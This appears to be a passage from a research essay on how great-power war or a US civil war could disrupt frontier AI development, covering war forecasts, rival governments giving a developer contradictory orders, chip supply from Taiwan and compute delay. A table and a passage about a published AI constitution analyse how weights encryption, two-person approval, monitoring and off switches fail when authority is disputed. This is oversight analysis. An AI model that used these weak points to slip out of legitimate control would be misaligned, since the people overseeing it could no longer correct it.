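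Five experienced forecasters who reviewed Clare's numbers put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, because they expected the power law to stop holding long before wars large enough to kill everyone. Vasco Grilo, another critic, fitted 111 kinds of statistical distribution to the deadliest years on record. The power law gave an annual extinction risk of about 0.012%, almost exactly Clare's figure, but the median of all 111 was about one in 16 trillion. No war in the data came close to causing extinction, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which curve is used to extrapolate. The few curves that give high estimates also barely affect the median, so using the mean instead can raise the result by many orders of magnitude.

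Clare conceded that his figure had been too high, but he thought a risk of one in trillions could not be right for a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads, where new weapons have changed what a war can do. He later estimated a 0.05% to 2% chance that war in the next century would cause any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Premise 2 does not depend on this dispute, because a war far too small to threaten the species could still ruin a frontier developer.

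### Current forecasts and what they count

On Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities from volunteer forecasters, the combined forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* was 22% in September 2026, down from 25% in June. About 3,300 people had taken part. Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?*, a question on a rival site, quotes the demanding Metaculus criteria in full. The war must kill at least ten million people, soldiers or civilians, and involve countries with 30% of the world's economic output or half its population. A country counts as involved only if it has suffered or inflicted at least 1,000 deaths in combat.

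A much smaller event would satisfy Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China ...?* (2021), which requires only 100 deaths by the same date. The sinking of one destroyer could be enough. The forecast was 49% in November 2025, up from 44.5% in January. On another Metaculus question, which asks about a war between the two countries rather than a clash, forecasters gave a 15% chance of one before 2035 (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021).

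The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, set a still higher threshold. Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions, estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 4% and the median expert 8%.

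These figures are easier to compare as hazard rates. The last column below gives the constant annual rate that would produce each forecast.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | US–China fighting kills 100, before 2050 | 49% | 2.8% |
| MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | US–China war before 2035 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Clare | Direct great-power conflict before 2050 | 30–40% | 1.3–1.9% |
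| Metaculus | World war with 10 million deaths, before 2050 | 22% | 1.1% |
| Clauset | War as deadly as the Second World War, per century | 43% | 0.6% |
| Clare | Third world war before 2050 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Persuasion Tournament | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 4–8% | 0.05–0.1% |

The estimated rate falls almost steadily as the event becomes more destructive, so most of the spread between estimates comes from different definitions. Some real disagreement remains, because Clare and the Metaculus forecasters mean roughly the same thing by a third world war, but their rates differ by a factor of nearly three.

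Forecasters also disagree within a single group. Four members of Samotsvety (2024), a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. One based the estimate on a chance of about 10% each for a US–China war and a Russia–NATO war by 2035, with perhaps half of such wars killing ten million people. Another thought a US–China war within ten years was more likely than not. The team published the geometric mean, 15%, while the ordinary average is 18%.

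Annual rates of 0.4% to 2% cover most of these views on the chance of a war between great powers, excluding minor clashes and global catastrophes. These rates imply a 2–10% chance over five years and 8–33% over twenty. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe for anyone who expects AI development to take decades. If it takes only a few years, war is unlikely but still worth planning for.

### Taiwan and the surveys of experts

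Surveys often sound more alarming than forecasts because they report how many people expect a war, not how likely those people think it is. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) describes a poll of 447 experts by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in late 2025. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years. That figure is not a probability. A yes-or-no survey could report that nobody expected war if every expert put the chance at 45%, and that everyone did if they all put it at 55%.

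Among those who expected a world war, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% in eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East. Of all respondents, 70% believed China would try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, up from 50% two years earlier. Which regions worry experts most also depends on the period they are asked about. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked more than 600 American experts about 2026 alone, they worried most about the Middle East and eastern Europe, according to the council's summary, *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions ...*.

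Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance in late 2025 that fighting between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2050, and a 75% chance that allied countries would support Taiwan militarily if that happened. Multiplying these gives about a 53% chance of both. This is close to the 49% for deadly fighting between America and China, so forecasters apparently see Taiwan as the most likely cause of such fighting. They thought nuclear conflict much less likely. In January 2025, forecasts on the Metaculus question *Will there be nuclear conflict between any of the US, China, and Taiwan* were 2% by 2030 and 4% by 2035.

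Many discussions of a war over Taiwan focus on 2027, largely because of statements by American officials. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson told senators that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years. In 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that Xi Jinping had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, though he added that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so. In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Ningrong Liu (2026), who grew up in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, calls the countdown a mirage. He points to what China is building in Fujian, including an airport three kilometres from an island that Taiwan controls, and argues that a government about to start a war would be fortifying that coast instead. This is decent evidence about Beijing's plans for the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s, since a crisis could override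 those plans, and airports and railways can also move troops. Forecasters also thought war was unlikely in the short term, and in late 2025 they put the chance of active warfare between America and China before 2027 at 2.5%.

### How far to trust long-range forecasts

Nobody has shown that people can forecast great-power wars decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. In 2023 he and his colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some reaching 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

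Forecasts of great-power war are hard to score. Anyone who had predicted "no war" with complete certainty every year since 1953 would have a perfect record, but that record would not show how large the risk was. A single outcome is also weak evidence of which forecast was better. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a world war before 2050 and another gives 20%, the absence of a war would favour the first by a ratio of only 90 to 80.

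Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on a question that closes in 2050. By November 2025, only 87 had answered the one on US–China fighting, while Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war ...?* (2025), which covered a single year, attracted about 2,100. Such neglect can produce contradictory forecasts. Late in 2025, Metaculus showed a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035 and also a 15% chance of one before 2050. If both questions define war the same way, this leaves no chance of a first war in the fifteen years in between. Only 60 people had contributed to the second figure. On Manifold, where traders bet play money, the little-traded market on a third world war put the chance at 60% before 2036 and 50% before 2038. These figures cannot both be right, because any war that starts before 2036 also starts before 2038.

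## Civil war and the question of who has authority over a developer

A civil war in a developer's home country may leave it with two governments, each forbidding it to obey the other, whereas a foreign war usually leaves it with one recognised government. Civil wars are fairly common worldwide but very rare in countries as rich as those where frontier developers have their offices, so forecasting models are least useful for those countries.

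### How researchers forecast civil wars

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues looked for conditions that preceded instability by two years. They counted 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003, including civil wars, collapses of democratic government and mass killings by states. A conflict counted as a civil war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths in total, at a rate of at least 100 a year. New episodes were rare, about one for every 50 country-years (one country observed for one year).

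Goldstone and colleagues matched each onset of instability with three countries in the same region that were stable at the time. Four predictors distinguished most of the unstable cases from the stable ones: the type of regime, infant mortality, war in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against a minority. The table gives their estimates for civil war alone.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds of civil war multiplied by |
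|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 28.5 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 7.0 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 1.7 |
| Armed conflict in four or more bordering countries | Fewer | 16.7 |
| High infant mortality (75th percentile) | Low (25th percentile) | 4.2 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 3.2 |

A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully free and fair, or political participation is not fully open. Factionalism means sharply polarised blocs compete for power and refuse to compromise. The estimate for partial democracies with factionalism is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 118. The figure for full democracies is too imprecise to show that they differ from full autocracies.

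The model correctly classified about 80% of the countries that fell into civil war and about 80% of those that did not. Because onsets are so rare, most of its warnings would still be wrong. With the same accuracy in 1,000 ordinary country-years, 19 of which preceded instability, it would flag about 15 of the 19 and about 196 of the other 981, so only one warning in fourteen would be right. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model did best in 1995–2004, the decade its authors had used to test it, and relatively poorly afterwards. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

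Civil wars are much more likely to start in poor countries than in rich ones. In a 2003 study, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin estimated that the chance of a civil war starting within a decade was 18% for a country near the bottom of the world income range, 11% for one near the middle, and 1% for one near the top.

ViEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts how many people will die in fighting for each month up to three years ahead. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which developed it with Uppsala University, reports that it correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 (PRIO, 2025). The ten countries it forecast to be deadliest in 2026 all already had armed conflicts. They ranged from Ukraine, with 28,300 expected deaths, to Burkina Faso, with 1,200.

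Much of this skill seems to come from knowing where people are already fighting. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model based solely on past patterns of conflict, which only the best version of ViEWS beat, by a narrow margin. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the ViEWS forecast for the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares of the map, but only seven squares reached that level.

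### Why rich democracies are hard to forecast

A model that predicts future violence from recent violence has little data to use for a country that has had none. The Task Force model has a similar problem. Goldstone and colleagues divide their 141 episodes among five regions, none of which includes the United States or Canada, and they class every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy. Any estimate for such a country is therefore an extrapolation from poorer and less democratic ones.

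Two of the four predictors are also of almost no use for America. It has only two land neighbours, so it can never border four countries at war, and its infant mortality is low by world standards. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the type of regime. Reclassifying the country from a full democracy to a partial democracy with factionalism multiplies the estimated odds of civil war by about 16, and people disagree about which class is right.

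The country's own history doesn't settle how high the risk is either. The United States has gone about 160 years without a civil war. The chance of a peace that long would be about 20% if the risk were a constant 1% a year, and 85% if it were 0.1%. The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of several per cent a year, but it can't distinguish between 1% and 0.1%, or show whether the risk has changed recently. Later models have a related weakness. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses government type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. The last of these lowers the forecast risk after a long peace, which is sensible on average but little help if the conditions behind the peace are disappearing.

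### The dispute over the United States

Barbara Walter, a political scientist who served on the Task Force, argues in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022) that the warning signs are present in America. She emphasises "anocracy", a form of government between democracy and autocracy, and factions organised around race, religion or ethnicity instead of policy, especially where a once-dominant group is losing status. At the end of 2020, the Center for Systemic Peace, which compiles the regime scores the Task Force used, lowered the United States to +5 on a scale from −10 to +10, just below its threshold for democracy.

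Walter puts the risk of civil war at about 4% a year for countries with both signs. If the conditions persisted, that would come to 18% over five years and 34% over ten. She expects something closer to an insurgency, with militias, bombings and assassinations, than to a war between uniformed armies.

It is doubtful that the 4% applies to the United States. The center raised the American score to +8 for 2021 but has since lowered it again. Even a score of +5 would put the country at the most democratic edge of the class, which runs from −5 to +5, and the country is far richer than nearly all the others in that range, so the class average is a poor guide to it.

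Benjamin Jensen and Joseph Young argue against Walter's view in *Is the United States Headed Toward a Civil War?* (2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They call the risk in 2025 "negligible". They argue that civil wars usually come from low incomes, weak central governments, terrain where rebels can hide and natural resources that rebels can seize, whereas America has a strong economy, a capable army and no group trying to secede. They think that turning polarisation into civil war would probably take years of organised fighting between the government and a resistance group, a serious split in the upper ranks of the military, and either an economic collapse or a major authoritarian consolidation of power. They instead expect tit-for-tat violence by lone gunmen, stirred up by social media.

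Jensen and Young also say that most research does not find polarisation to be a primary cause of civil war. This seems to conflict with the Task Force's results, in which factionalism in a partial democracy was the strongest predictor. But that finding concerns factionalism combined with weak institutions, and most of the countries it was based on were not rich. Goldstone and colleagues themselves argue that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency, and that rebellions become dangerous when elites are divided. The two sides agree that a split among the people who command the state's forces would be a serious sign, and disagree mostly about how close America is to one. The critics seem right that open civil war is unlikely in the next few years, but the data do not support calling the risk "negligible".

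### What forecasters and the public expect

The combined forecast on Metaculus' *Will the USA enter a second civil war before 2031?* (2021) was 3% in December 2024, from 727 forecasters, and still 3% in October 2025. That is about 0.6% a year. A conflict counts only if the president invokes the Insurrection Act, which lets him use troops at home, and fighting involving American forces then kills at least 500 people within six months. Forecasters evidently see widespread disorder as a very different event, since the forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be major civil unrest or rioting in America before 2031?* (2023) was 75% in October 2025, though only 79 people had contributed.

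Looser definitions and thinner markets give higher numbers. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will a U.S. Civil War occur before January 1st, 2027?* put the chance at 13%. That question requires organised factions and 500 casualties, but casualties include injuries as well as deaths. The market is also small and uses play money, so traders gain little by correcting a price that is too high.

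Most expert surveys cover problems milder than civil war. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) gives the full results of the Council on Foreign Relations survey about 2026, which only about 4% of the invited experts answered. Respondents rated "growing political violence and popular unrest in the United States" as high in impact and likely to happen in 2026, whereas a year earlier respondents had rated it only moderately likely. Other surveys measure the health of democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks academics to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025. Neither survey gives a probability of civil war.

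The public also expects more violence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,537 adults in June 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *As US nears 250th birthday, poll shows many Americans doubt it will* (2026), 77% thought political violence was likely to increase within five years. Two-thirds agreed that American democracy was in danger of failing, up from 57% in August 2025. Far fewer people expect a civil war. In a 2023 survey that Jensen and Young cite, 5.7% agreed strongly or very strongly that "there will be a civil war here in the next few years", and 3.8% that one was needed "to set things right". Such figures depend heavily on how strongly people must agree to be counted. In a 2022 survey by researchers at the University of California, Davis, about half of Americans agreed at least "somewhat" that a civil war was coming, but only about 14% agreed strongly or very strongly.

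A developer has most reason to fear a loss of agreement about who is in charge, which none of these questions covers. Sporadic violence can kill many people while everyone still accepts the same courts. In a disputed election, two people claim one office, possibly without violence. In a constitutional crisis, one part of the state denies that another has the authority it claims, for example when officials refuse to obey a court. Either could produce contradictory orders without a civil war. A civil war also may not produce them everywhere, as in Northern Ireland, where the conflict killed about 3,500 people over three decades while courts and ministries in London went on working. The 3% forecast is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a developer is to face rival authorities, and the true figure is probably higher.

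### Civil war in research on AI risk

Civil wars fall within the "non-great-power conflict" that Kempkey and colleagues studied in their August 2026 paper. They start by assuming that such conflicts matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk, and ask whether the gap might be less than a factor of ten. They test three hypotheses: that these conflicts make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm if people lose control of advanced AI.

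One model of great-power war multiplies four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often that leads towards direct fighting, and how often attempts to calm the conflict fail. Another treats smaller conflicts as raising the background risk, for instance by damaging trust between rivals. A model of terrorism multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the severity of the result.

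The paper estimates how likely each quantity in these formulas is to rise, but does not put numbers into the formulas. It uses a scale from British intelligence on which "likely or probable" means 55–75%. These probabilities apply only to the direction of a change, so a "highly likely" effect could be tiny. The paper finds it likely that smaller conflicts will raise the chance of great-power war as AI advances, and "likely or probable" that they will increase the harm from terrorism. One reason is that fighters can use skills learned in war zones elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although the paper notes that the growth began before reports of cartel members training in Ukraine.

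The main evidence against their first hypothesis is the Cold War, in which they count dozens of proxy conflicts but no direct war between the superpowers. They reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it because they had hours to decide and working channels of communication, both of which AI may take away. The record is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a low risk. They may have conceded too much by not counting Korea, which meets Levy's definition of a great-power war and which they themselves say began as a civil conflict. At least one civil war has therefore led to a great-power war since 1945.

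The paper doesn't estimate the risk from great-power war, so it can't establish whether the gap is less than a factor of ten. It also leaves out interactions between the routes to catastrophe and may count the spread of AI to armed groups more than once. Its examples of civil war include Sudan and Angola, which are far from any frontier developer. But a civil war in a developer's home country would make it acutely difficult to control a dangerous AI system because, according to the paper, "no actor may have uncontested jurisdiction" to inspect the system or shut it down, even after people have traced the danger to it.

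### Two authorities giving orders

In peacetime, American law is clear that valid federal law prevails when federal and state orders conflict. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers. Within a few weeks, the same guardsmen had obeyed the governor's orders and then the president's opposite ones, because nobody doubted that Eisenhower was president.

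Courts are much less help when the dispute is over which government is lawful. In 1842 two rival governments claimed to rule Rhode Island, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court in *Luther v. Borden* (1849). The court declined to choose between them, saying the matter belonged to Congress and the president. A developer could not expect them to settle the question if the presidency itself were in dispute.

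A company holding something both sides want can try to wait. From 2019, rival boards of Venezuela's central bank, one loyal to Nicolás Maduro and the other to Juan Guaidó, claimed about $1.9 billion of gold in the Bank of England's vaults. The Bank of England kept the gold while the courts considered who could give it instructions, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British judges had to follow their own government's recognition of Guaidó. Waiting is harder with an AI model, because hospitals, firms and government offices may be using it every day. The developer has to either leave it running, which benefits someone, or switch it off, which cuts off people who depend on it.

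Obeying whoever controls the territory during a civil war may not protect a company later. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy made Southern debtors pay it what they owed to Northern creditors. In *Williams v. Bruffy* (1877), the Supreme Court held that such a payment did not cancel the debt. The courts did accept many routine acts of the rebel states, such as recognizing marriages. So a developer that kept a hospital's system running for the losing side would probably be safer than one that gave that side its model weights.

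When a developer does not know who is entitled to what, giving access to a model through its servers is also a less dangerous mistake than handing over the weights. The developer can end that access later, but it cannot take back weights that someone has copied. An emergency order that an undisputed government might lawfully enforce is a different problem, because the developer at least knows whose order it is.

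A civil war would also divide regulators. California requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, while federal specialists test models under voluntary agreements. In a conflict between Washington and Sacramento, either side might treat a report to the other as helping an enemy. Foreign evaluators could keep testing, but they have no power to compel an American company. A developer might end up with no one able to make it fix faults, even if several bodies could still find them.

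### Contradictory orders in practice

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in a western state and its largest data centre in a southern one. After a disputed presidential election, the western state's governor refuses to recognise the federal administration. The administration orders the developer to give federal agencies its best model and cut off the western state's access. The governor orders the developer to keep serving the state's police and hospitals and to cut off the federal government.

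The developer's lawyers start from the rule that federal law prevails over state law. But the governor argues that the people in Washington do not lawfully hold office, so the rule doesn't settle whose order to follow. The lawyers ask a federal court, but it may take weeks to rule, and the losing side may ignore the ruling. The developer has to act in the meantime. Each side has ordered it to serve them and not the other, so serving both or neither would disobey both orders.

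In a civil war, federal agents could enter a developer's data centre while state police sent by the governor arrive at its headquarters. The agents would have the machines that store the weights, but the weights would be encrypted and the employees who can release the keys would be in the west. The state police could reach those employees but not the machines.

Much then depends on the staff. Suppose two engineers must approve any release of the weights. If they support opposite sides, the weights stay locked, but an urgent security fix that needs the same approvals may also be delayed. If both believe Washington is the lawful authority, they can release the keys, and the security system will record a valid approval. Two colleagues who support the governor can do the same with a backup copy. Both sides would then have the model, and a later court ruling could not undo the release.

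Several of the developer's safeguards would still work, but most of them depend on a legitimate principal, meaning a person or body whose right to give instructions everyone accepts.

| Safeguard | What still works | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse help with biological weapons | Applies to users on either side | Nobody with the weights retrains the model |
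| Encrypting the weights | Stops thieves who lack the keys | The right people hold the keys |
| Requiring two approvals | Stops a lone defector | Employees do not divide into loyal pairs |
| Logging and monitoring | Shows who used the model and how | Someone trustworthy reads the logs and can act |
| A remote off switch | Stops the servers it reaches | People agree on who may use it |
| Testing before release | Finds dangerous abilities | Someone can stop the release |

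Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes whose instructions Claude should follow. It directs Claude to withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or otherwise taken over the authority to instruct it. This is a reasonable response to theft, but in the case above both sides would claim to be restoring lawful control, and much of Claude's evidence would come from whoever was running it. If a model stopped work whenever authority was in doubt, people could also disable it easily by raising questions about who was in charge.

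### Nuclear weapons under divided authority

The Soviet Union's last months offer precedents for what can happen to dangerous technology when a state collapses. In August 1991, plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev isolated him in his Crimean villa for three days and cut the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. One of the plotters was the defence minister, who had another of the three briefcases. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, leaving strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads.

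The new states agreed that Russia's president could use the weapons only with the consent of the other three leaders. Moscow kept the launch codes, but the warheads in Ukraine were on territory that Kyiv controlled, and Ukraine claimed them as its property. In 1992 it asked officers in the strategic forces to swear loyalty to Ukraine, and some did while others refused. The last warheads did not leave Ukraine until 1996, after it had received reactor fuel and security assurances. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 by seizing Crimea.

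Technical locks gave the politicians time, because Ukraine could not readily fire the missiles and Russia could not remove them without Ukrainian help. Encrypting a model's weights and keeping the keys elsewhere might also give politicians time. The Soviet case is a weaker guide to reaching a settlement, because officials could count the warheads and put them on trains, but nobody can be sure of having collected every copy of a file. Task Force researchers class the Soviet break-up as an adverse regime change, not a civil war, so it also shows that authority over very dangerous technology can split without a civil war.

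After Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022, the Ukrainian operator and a new Russian one each claimed authority over the same workers, who had to keep the plant safe while deciding whose contract to sign. In April 1961, while rebel generals held Algiers, France set off a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian Sahara. Historians still argue about whether the French government rushed the test to keep the bomb from the rebels. A developer could similarly keep a model from rebels by deleting its weights, if it could find every copy in time. During the 1992–93 war in Abkhazia, a region that broke away from Georgia, scientists fled a research institute in Sukhumi that held a small amount of highly enriched uranium. When Russian specialists got in several years later, the uranium was gone. They knew it was missing from checking the old inventory, but a developer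 couldn't detect a copied model that way, because the original would still be there.

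## What war does to chips, data centres and power

Premise 2 is that war would badly damage AI development, oversight, or both. The physical damage is the easier part to check, because frontier AI depends on equipment that a few companies make in a few places. A war that cut off those places would sharply slow the growth of compute, but the chips already in data centres would keep working.

### From design to data centre

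Nvidia, AMD, Google and others design AI chips, mostly in the United States, and nearly always pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC's plants, called fabs, build circuits on discs of silicon in more than a thousand steps over about three months. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory so that data can move between them quickly. Other firms assemble the packaged chips into servers.

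| Stage | Main suppliers | Where the work is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom; Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of leading-edge chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan |
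| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwanese firms, with plants in several countries |

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, those with the smallest and most efficient transistors, according to a 2026 Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times as *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. That may be a little high today, since an industry study gave almost the same share for 2019, before TSMC began production in Arizona. Taiwan's share of packaging for the best AI chips is harder to establish but probably also very large. Jacobs notes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the chips from the first wafer (a disc of finished circuits) TSMC's Arizona plant made for Nvidia still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

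The dependence on Taiwan extends well beyond TSMC. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house chip. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to its own design therefore still depends on Taiwan.

### Blockade, invasion and sanctions

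A blockade would do most of its damage by cutting off Taiwan's imports. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to export by air, although airlines would probably stop flying and insurers would probably stop covering flights if China declared the airspace closed. Fuel has to come by sea. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy, generates nearly half its electricity from natural gas, and stores only enough gas for about eleven days. It has larger reserves of coal, and the government could ration household electricity to keep the fabs running. But TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity, so in a long blockade the government would have to choose between powering the fabs and powering homes and other businesses.

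An invasion of Taiwan could destroy its chip fabs or leave them without staff to run them. Even if China captured the fabs intact, sanctions would probably stop production, because they need parts, chemicals and software from the United States, Europe and Japan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader would find the fabs inoperable for this reason.

Governments can also cut off chips by law, without any fighting near a factory. They can choose which buyers to restrict, whereas a fab put out of action supplies no one. In July 2026 the United States allowed two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, to buy advanced American chips without an export licence. That permission ends on 6 April 2027 unless American officials decide otherwise (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war*, 2026).

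### How a fab stops without being bombed

Small faults have disrupted TSMC's production before. In August 2018 a computer virus arrived with the software for a new machine and halted several plants for up to three days. A few months later a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that fabs use to print circuits, ruined many wafers. TSMC expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter, although it made up part of the loss by bringing other production forward. In a war, an enemy could cause such faults deliberately. TSMC might also disable its own equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, which makes the most advanced machines, could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

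War could also leave a fab short of staff. Engineers might flee, join the army or be unable to get to work, and people who have spent years learning a fab's processes are hard to replace.

Chipmakers have coped with shocks that looked serious. Before 2022, Ukraine supplied about half the world's purified neon, a gas that many chipmaking lasers need. Its two main producers stopped work when Russia invaded, but fabs kept making chips by using their stocks and finding other suppliers. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. In both cases the fabs could still get power, spare parts and outside help, but a blockade would threaten all three at once for months.

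### What the loss would cost and what could replace it

Estimates of the economic cost of a conflict over Taiwan vary widely because they include different things. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity a year at risk, excluding sanctions and most knock-on effects. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war that drew in the United States would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, or 10% of world output, including the effects of lost chips, blocked shipping, sanctions and a financial shock. It put the cost of a blockade without a war at about 5% of world output.

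A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, cited by Jacobs, forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11%. Bloomberg Economics expected America to lose only 6.7% even in a full war. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how soon manufacturers could find substitutes or redesign their products. The association was also lobbying for chip subsidies in 2022, so it had a reason to favour a high figure. Neither estimate measures the damage to AI, which could be much worse than the average because frontier developers mostly can't redesign their products around older chips, as carmakers often can.

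New American plants would replace only part of the loss this decade. Jacobs reports that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona and agreed to add four more by 2028. Current projects across the country should raise American chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030, but America would still have only about 10% of world output. That figure covers all chips, so it is a poor guide to America's share of AI chips. TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for the most advanced chips will eventually be in Arizona.

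President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, shortages of labour and water are reasons to doubt that new American plants will make a meaningful difference in time. Packaging matters just as much. Until American plants can package chips at scale, a war over Taiwan could leave chips made in Arizona unusable, because the only plants able to finish them could be under blockade. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at a large Arizona plant in 2028.

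A war over Taiwan may set back some countries' developers more than others. The same article reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on Chinese companies using foreign fabs, including TSMC's, for advanced chips. If China manages to supply itself, a war would cut American developers off from their main source of chips, while Chinese developers would still have a smaller but steadier one. But China's own fabs still depend on some foreign equipment, which sanctions would make harder to get.

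### How far a chip shortage would set AI back

A war that stopped the supply of new chips would not remove the old ones. New chips add to the stock of compute already in use.

Suppose that installed compute doubles every year without war, and that a war cuts each year's additions to 10% of what they would have been. Starting from 1 unit, the stock would normally gain 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second, reaching 4. During the war it gains 0.1 and then 0.2, reaching 1.3. Without the war, the stock would have reached 1.3 after about 0.4 years, so two years of war leave it about 1.6 years behind.

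More generally, if compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and a war cuts additions by a fraction *c*, then after *t* years

stock = 1 + (1 − *c*)(*g*^*t* − 1)

years behind trend = *t* − ln(stock) / ln(*g*)

Published estimates put the growth of AI computing capacity at more than a doubling each year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated early in 2026 that the world's capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its earlier estimate for Nvidia chips alone was about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

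| Yearly growth | Cut in additions | Stock after two years | Stock without the war | Years behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 2.5 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 2-fold | 90% | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2.3-fold | 90% | 1.4 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 3.3-fold | 90% | 2.0 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

With faster growth, the war leaves a smaller share of the expected compute (18% at Epoch AI's newer rate, against 33% with a yearly doubling), but the delay is slightly shorter. At the newer rate, a tenth of the expected additions still doubles the stock, and the trend would have reached that reduced level later in the two years. The size of the cut affects the delay more than the growth rate does. Losing half of new supply delays compute by about eight months, while losing 90% delays it by most of the length of the war.

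The 90% figure is near the pessimistic end. It roughly matches the loss of all leading-edge production in Taiwan with no replacement, and leaves out chips already in warehouses or on their way to customers. But the calculation also assumes that no existing chips wear out or burn in an attack. If 5% of the stock failed each year, the first 90% case would end with about 1.2 units instead of 1.3.

AI would probably fall behind by less than compute does, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued through a war, two years of better methods would let each chip do the work of eight. With the yearly doubling and the 90% cut, this would leave developers about eight months behind the trend instead of 1.6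 years. But researchers need spare compute to test new methods, so methods would probably improve more slowly too.

During a two-year chip shortage, developers could keep serving customers with their existing models, but they would have to divide a nearly fixed supply of chips between customers, research and training new models. The shortage would seriously delay AI development but would not end it.

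### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

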